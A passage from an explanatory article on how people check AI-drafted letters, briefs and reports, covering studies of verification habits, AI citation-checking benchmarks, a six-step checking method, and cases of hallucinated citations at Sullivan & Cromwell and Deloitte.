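Before counting, they removed very common words and reduced the rest to their basic forms, so "optimized" and "optimize" counted as the same word. A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance.

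The score treats all changes alike. Suppose that a draft has 150 words left after this preparation and contains one wrong figure.

| What the editor does | Reliance score | Is the error still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every statement and corrects the figure | 0.99 | No |
| Replaces 38 other words to improve the style | 0.75 | Yes |
| Replaces 120 other words to improve the style | 0.20 | Yes |

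The careful editor appears to rely on the AI almost completely, while the person who rewrites most of the text and keeps the error appears highly independent. Some important corrections might not count, because standard lists of common words to leave out usually include "all", "most" and "some". Changing "all of the flats" to "some of the flats" could therefore leave the score at 1. The researchers did keep words such as "not".

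*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) shows that AI text can also influence writers who don't copy it. In the study, 47 people wrote two short responses to an O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. Responses written with a suggestion were closer to it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, mostly when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than a list of points. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned its general direction and only 10 mentioned its wording. A writer can therefore reword a draft completely and still keep its argument, even if that argument is wrong.

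Welzel and Vincent also distinguish adopting AI text from relying on it too much. Keeping a good sentence is sensible, and their suggestions contained no deliberate errors, so their experiment could not show whether adoption did any harm. PaperTrail's score of 0.75 doesn't show harm either, because keeping three quarters of the draft was the right decision if three quarters of it was sound.

Edit distance can show whether a new display makes people edit more, without anyone having to judge the quality of the writing. But the PaperTrail study did not assess whether participants removed unsupported claims or restored missing ones, and it lists this among its limitations. Its result therefore doesn't show whether people caught more errors. A more direct test would plant known errors in a draft, give people different source displays and count the errors that remain.

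### When the output looks finished

Merely looking at a document may also make people check less. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) compared conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, with conversations in which it did not. The sample was 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, of which 1,209 included an artifact. A Claude model checked each conversation for 11 user behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use.

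| User behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People who were producing something gave fuller instructions but did less visible checking. The largest drop was in pointing out that something was missing, which would have saved the appeal memo. Users did this in about five fewer of every 100 conversations with an artifact than in those without one.

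The drop is more striking because these users also revised more. Across the whole sample, conversations with revision were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to the model's reasoning as those without. Longer conversations leave more room for any behaviour, which probably explains some of that difference. Still, someone on the fourth version of a letter has had several chances to ask where a figure came from and may never have asked.

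Anthropic suggests that polished output may seem to need no further questions, which would fit what Oliveira and colleagues found about surface cues. But the comparison is observational, and Anthropic gives other explanations. Facts matter less in designing a web page than in a legal analysis, so conversations that produced artifacts may have needed less fact-checking. The figures also combine documents with code and other outputs, so they are hard to apply to letters alone.

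Much checking also happens outside the chat. A programmer runs the code, and the caseworker may compare the letter with the survey on paper or show it to a colleague. The classifier would record no fact-checking in either case. The sample covers only people who had longer conversations with Claude, and Anthropic thinks they are probably more experienced than the public. The differences therefore give reason to suspect that finished-looking text discourages questions, but they don't measure how many errors people miss.

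Users may still trust AI output even when a product forces them to stop and look. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a literature review tool with mandatory checkpoints. After a short trial, 22 of the 63 users rated their trust in AI summaries they had not checked at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Waiting for something to look wrong

Most people know that AI makes mistakes, and many say they look for them. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers work at Google and at the research institute of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns.

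People answered an open-ended question about whether, why and how they check the AI's output. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or never. One of them said they used AI "to be quick and that's an extra step". A quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine or another website.

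About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts something they already know. This saves time and can catch an invented street or a total that doesn't add up, but it misses plausible errors because they give the user no reason to check. None of the errors in the caseworker's drafts would have looked suspicious. "17 of the 40 flats" reads as naturally as "11 of the 40 flats", and the Private Housing Team sounds like a real council department.

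Kelley and colleagues point out this problem themselves, and it grows as models improve. Suppose an older model makes eight errors in a report, two of which look odd. A user who checks only odd-looking statements catches those two and misses six. If a newer model makes four errors and none looks odd, the same user misses all four. The second report ends up with fewer errors, but the user caught none of them, down from 25%, and had no reminder that errors occur. Some respondents said they had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the results.

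In interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers also tended to assume that a paper's citations were sound unless something made them doubt it. After finding one mistake, they became more suspicious of the paper. If the first few citations in a draft are correct, such a reader has no reason to check the rest.

A source display could replace this trigger with a better one. A missing citation or a cited passage about the wrong subject can draw attention to a sentence that reads well. But readers will only notice that a passage is about the wrong subject if they open it.

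### What people say and what they do

Checking looks far more common in surveys than in experiments that track it.

| Study | What counted as checking | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | Saying so in a survey | 75% of people, at least sometimes |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Looking at a source while a researcher watched | 64% of cases with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |
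| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students still rarely clicked on references, and the click rate was highest with ChatGPT, at about 12%. The students' satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5.

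The survey and the experiments do not necessarily contradict each other, because the survey measures how many people check, while the experiments mostly measure how many answers are checked. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked only 10% of answers, but 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Everyone in that 42% could truthfully say that they sometimes check. For a letter with 20 factual statements, the share of statements checked matters much more than whether the writer ever checks.

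Both methods also have a bias. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and the two parts of the work by Kim and colleagues suggest that people behave differently when watched. Participants looked at sources more than twice as often with a researcher on the call as alone online. However, those on the call had often asked for the sources themselves, which would also make them more likely to look.

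Click counts, on the other hand, leave out people who search elsewhere, ask a colleague or already know the answer. A mouse movement can also be accidental. The participants had little reason to care whether Theta was right about Brazil, whereas several survey respondents said they check because a client or employer will see the result.

The rate for a letter that someone has to sign is therefore probably higher than 10% or 26% of statements, but nobody appears to have measured it. A manager who asks staff whether they check AI drafts will mostly hear yes, and would learn more by asking which sources they opened for a specific letter.

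## Checking the draft and answering for it

The caseworker can tell a manager which sources they opened only if they checked the letter methodically and kept notes. Six steps, taken in order, cover the kinds of error described so far. Nobody appears to have tested them as a set. After the first step, they are ordered mainly by how long they take, quickest first, because a two-minute search that exposes an invented study saves an hour of reading.

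### Six checks in order

The times below are rough estimates for the two-page letter.

| Step | Errors it catches | Cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the claims that would do harm if false | Serious claims with no source | 10 minutes | Someone who knows what the letter is for |
| Confirm that each source exists | Invented sources, mismatched names | 1–2 minutes per source | Anyone, or software |
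| Open the source at the cited place | Wrong pages, links to the wrong document | 2–5 minutes per source | Anyone with access to the source |
| Compare quotations and figures exactly | Altered quotations, changed numbers | Under a minute each | Anyone, or software |
| Ask whether the source supports the full claim | Overreach, misstated content | 5 minutes to an hour per claim | Someone who understands the subject |
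| Look for omissions and assumptions | Missing facts, a real rule applied to the wrong case | 15–30 minutes | Someone who knows the case |

The list of claims should include sentences without a citation, because someone who only follows links will never check them. For each sentence, the caseworker can ask what would happen if it were false. If the 14-day deadline is wrong, the charity might wrongly accuse the council of a breach on day 15. The council would certainly contest "years of neglect", and a letter to the wrong team could delay the inspection. If a claim would do harm if false and has no source, the caseworker should find one or remove the claim from the letter.

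To confirm that a study exists, the caseworker should search for its title and author in a catalogue or search engine. Asking the assistant doesn't help, because it can generate a false "yes" as easily as a false reference. How hard it is to check a court decision depends on the country. Liu and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal which noted that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of Canadian judgments. The free American databases have more gaps, so failing to find a case there is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

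After opening the source, the caseworker should check whether it is the original. If the health review takes its asthma figure from an older study, the caseworker needs to open that study too. A reader could catch an error like the KPMG report's claim about UBS in the same way.

The caseworker should compare quotations and figures in the final text exactly with the source. The sentences around a quotation can show whether the author was repeating someone else's view. If the assistant revises the letter after this check, "11 of the 40 flats" can change again, so the caseworker needs to recheck every altered passage.

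To judge whether a passage supports a claim, it helps to paste the passage beside the claim and underline every word in the claim that has no counterpart in the passage. Suppose the letter says "Children in damp homes are twice as likely to develop asthma" and the review says that asthma is more common among children in damp homes. The caseworker would underline "twice" and "develop", because the passage doesn't give that figure or say whether the damp or the asthma came first.

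In the last step, the caseworker sets the draft aside and lists from the case file what the council needs to know, then compares the list with the letter. This would show that the letter leaves out the three flats with infants. The caseworker also checks every name, role, date and place against the file, which would show that a housing association owns the block. A volunteer who knows nothing about housing can find sources and compare quotations, but cannot do this step.

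### What automatic checkers find

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues, who sorted citation errors into five types, also tested how well AI models find them. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 passages in which language models described court rulings, 258 of them wrongly. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty.

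The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the excerpts. Each checker was a model working as an agent. It could look up a citation in the free database CourtListener, open the decision, search its text and search the web. It kept a running list that marked each item as correct, hallucinated or pending, and it had to stop after 30 steps.

Three measures describe the results. They concern how well a checker finds errors, so they differ from the citation precision and recall described earlier:

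recall = errors the checker flagged / all errors

precision = errors the checker flagged / everything it flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a recall of 84.4% with the search tools and 58.2% without them. Its F1 with the tools was 55.0%, and the formula then gives its precision:

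precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

The paper reports that 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were actually wrong, so about six in ten were fine. A passage here is a piece of text such as a case number, a quotation or a description of a ruling, and one citation can contain several.

Gaps in the database caused some of the false alarms. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as hallucinated, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%.

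GPT-5 found every non-existent citation, every mismatched name, 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated rulings. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

I would not rely on the perfect score for non-existent citations. The researchers made these citations from random numbers and the names of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A model that invents a case usually places it in a real series, where it is harder to spot. But the planted misquotations replaced only one or two words with synonyms, so they were probably harder to find than many real misquotations.

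Suppose a lawyer runs GPT-5 on a brief with 40 citations, five of them faulty. At 84.4% recall, it would find about four of the faulty citations and miss one. It would also raise about 14 false alarms, if it flags correct citations at the same rate as on the benchmark. At the benchmark's 41% precision, four detected faults would come with only about six false alarms, but a quarter of the benchmark's citations were faulty, compared with an eighth in this brief.

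The researchers also tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. It had a precision of 76.1%, a recall of 62.8% and an F1 of 68.8%. The table applies both results to the brief.

| Expected result for the brief | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty citations found | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Faulty citations missed | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| False alarms at the benchmark's precision | 6 | 1 |
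| False alarms if they rise with the number of correct citations | 14 | 2 |

Claude Code has the better F1, but it would miss more than twice as many faulty citations. For someone about to sign a brief, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed error may lead to a fine, so GPT-5's result is probably more useful. Even with GPT-5, there is a 57% chance of missing at least one of the five errors, if the misses are independent.

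Real briefs may also be harder than these excerpts. Half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, which would come to roughly 180 steps for a brief with 40 citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of its runs, and more than a third of the errors it missed were ones it had not finished checking when it stopped.

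A checker is therefore a good first pass for finding invented cases and mismatched names, but someone still needs to read the remaining citations. Demir's experiment with pairs of models suggests the same. When he counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary look-up, the best arrangement for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

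On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge to apologise because the filing contained citations that AI tools had invented and authorities they had misquoted, as Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

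Counts of the errors vary. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* gives about three dozen, and The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* gives 42. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections across the motion and several related documents. The corrected errors include wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that are not in the cited cases.

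None of these figures is a count of hallucinations. The firm attributed some errors wholly or partly to people, and some corrections only changed the format of references to human rights reports. It found no AI-related errors in its other filings in the case.

The firm already had strict rules. Its lawyers could use AI tools only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracked who had completed them. In the training, the firm told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The office manual required them to check all AI output independently before it left the firm. Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed these rules. The firm also requires a separate review of citations, whether or not anyone has used AI, but the reviewers missed the errors too.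 Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found them.

The training records could show that a lawyer knew the rule, but not whether anyone had opened a particular case for this motion. Press accounts of the letter mention no record that showed this. A useful record has one line for each citation, with the page opened, the supporting passage, the checker's name and the date, so a partner can see before signing which citations remain unchecked.

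A second review also adds little if the reviewer assumes that the first one worked. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80% of the errors when working from scratch. If their misses are independent, 4% of the errors get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first and reads only for style, 20% get through, even though the firm can truthfully report two reviews. Nobody outside the firm knows whether this happened at Sullivan & Cromwell. Above the Law suggests that people edit more lightly when a draft reaches them nearly finished. That fits the evidence on polished output, but it is only an opinion about this case.

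The tool matters too, because an answer with working links is easier to check than one without. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* points out that the letter does not name the tool.

The opposing firm may have caught the errors because it had a stronger motive to look for them. Law360 reports that earlier in 2026, lawyers from Boies Schiller apologised in a case against Amazon for failing to catch hallucinated content from a lawyer at another firm on their own side. Two incidents are weak evidence, but an opponent benefits from every error they find, while for a colleague an error mostly means extra work. The charity could ask whoever reviews the caseworker's letter to read it as the council's lawyer would, looking for a sentence that would discredit the rest.

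### Courts and the person who signs

Dietderich accepted personal responsibility under the bankruptcy court's version of Rule 11, the federal rule that makes lawyers responsible for what they sign. Courts also hold lawyers responsible for text that someone else wrote. According to Wilbur, the Alberta Court of Appeal held in *Reddy v. Saroya* that a lawyer "bears ultimate responsibility" for invented citations in a document that an outside contractor had drafted.

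Recent penalties vary. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. A Connecticut lawyer was fined $3,500 even though he expressed remorse and promised to change how he checked his work, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*.

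The penalties can be much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Another judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered costs of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

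The number of recorded cases keeps rising despite sanctions. The public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations listed 1,334 in April 2026, according to The Global Legal Post, and 2,203 by 19 October, an increase of almost five a day. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, and more people now use AI, so it does not show that sanctions are ineffective. Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions come too late and do nothing about the lack of affordable ways to check. This lack especially affects people without lawyers, who often do not know that an assistant can invent a case.

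Some courts and regulators want to put the duty in writing. According to Demir, the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval in June 2026 to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings (what courts decided) are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, but had not adopted the change by October.

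As Demir describes them, both proposals concern the finished document and would apply however the lawyer produced it. They would cover invented cases and altered quotations, but probably not the memo that gave the client 30 days to appeal, because the rule it cited was real and the memo quoted the right number.

### Clients who ask how a report was made

A court can read the cases a lawyer cites, but a client who buys a report often lacks the time or expertise to check it, and so may also ask how the consultants made it. Two reports by the consulting firm Deloitte show that the client may learn little from the answer.

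In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on welfare. The report cost about A$440,000. On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the final report, a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references that an academic had noticed. The department has released letters that show what followed.

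The report cited page numbers in two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither work existed. The journalist could not trace an article the report attributed to Carolyn Adams. The report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, and the journalist questioned whether the article supported the passage that cited it. According to Fortune (2025), the report also falsely attributed quotations to a federal judge, which Deloitte later removed.

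The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. In a letter to Australia's finance department on 2 September, Deloitte disclosed that it had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department objected that Deloitte had never told it about these other uses. It asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and to explain how it had verified the references. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

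Deloitte then corrected the references and the case summary and added a note about AI to the report's methods description. But by Deloitte's account, the note recorded the approved use of AI in the technical work. In the wording quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, Deloitte named the model, GPT-4o, and stated that the department had licensed the software. A reader who knew only this note would look for AI errors in the analysis of the code, although the known errors were in the citations and the case summary.

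Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. The new references don't show whether that is true, because a writer can find a source for a claim after making it. A critic quoted by Graphic Online concluded from the changes that one original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the corrected version with another on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

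The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte just under C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan for staffing its health service, published in May 2025. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that a local news outlet, The Independent, revealed in November that the plan cited papers that did not exist. According to CTV News, one was supposedly about the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally, the kind of evidence a staffing plan depends on. Another was attributed to the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy and six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with.

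Deloitte told Fortune that it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations". Even this limited use matters, because readers rely on the references to check the rest of a report, and Deloitte had used AI on them in both countries.

The Canadian contract, signed in 2023, had no terms about AI. The province now requires bidders to state whether and how they plan to use AI, and can audit that use, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Alberta asks companies to keep documentation for such an audit, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia have no such provisions.

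A declaration would have given the province a reason to ask questions, but a consultant could truthfully declare "AI will help with citations" and still deliver invented papers. A contract could also require a copy of the cited page for every reference that supports a recommendation. The consultant could not supply a page from a paper that does not exist, and an official could read the pages supplied. This would add some work for the consultant, though little if someone had already opened the sources.

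### Naming the tool or showing the sources

In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to imagine reading or writing various texts and to judge whether the writer should disclose the use of AI. Readers considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. Both groups considered it more necessary when much of the AI's text went straight into the final version. The writer's level of effort had no significant effect.

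Readers and writers disagreed most clearly about cases where the writer let the AI take the lead. In those cases, readers saw a greater need for disclosure, while writers saw less. If people behave as they answered, voluntary disclosure will be least common where readers want it most. But the study measured opinions about hypothetical situations, so it doesn't show whether disclosure helps anyone find an error.

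Writers still have good reasons to disclose AI use. Some courts require it, and a client may have forbidden AI use or may worry about confidential data. A disclosure may also prompt a reader to check more carefully, but it applies equally to every sentence. If the caseworker writes "drafted with AI assistance" at the foot of the letter, the council can't tell from that note whether to doubt the figure for mouldy flats or the 14-day deadline.

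A precise reference points to a particular claim and gives the reader something to look up. In the Australian report, the false references named an author, a title and pages, so the journalist could ask the supposed author whether the works existed, even though the report had no note about AI at that point. The KPMG report had 12 references that were too vague to trace, so readers could not check them this way.

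Showing the sources is therefore much more useful for finding errors than naming the tool, provided someone opens the sources. But showing them does not reveal omissions or wrong assumptions, so the caseworker has to find those before signing.

The caseworker can provide both kinds of transparency briefly. The letter can disclose the use of the assistant in one line and give a page number for each source. The charity can keep the record of checks in its own file. If the council disputes the asthma claim, a colleague can use that record to see who opened the health review, when, and which passage they relied on.
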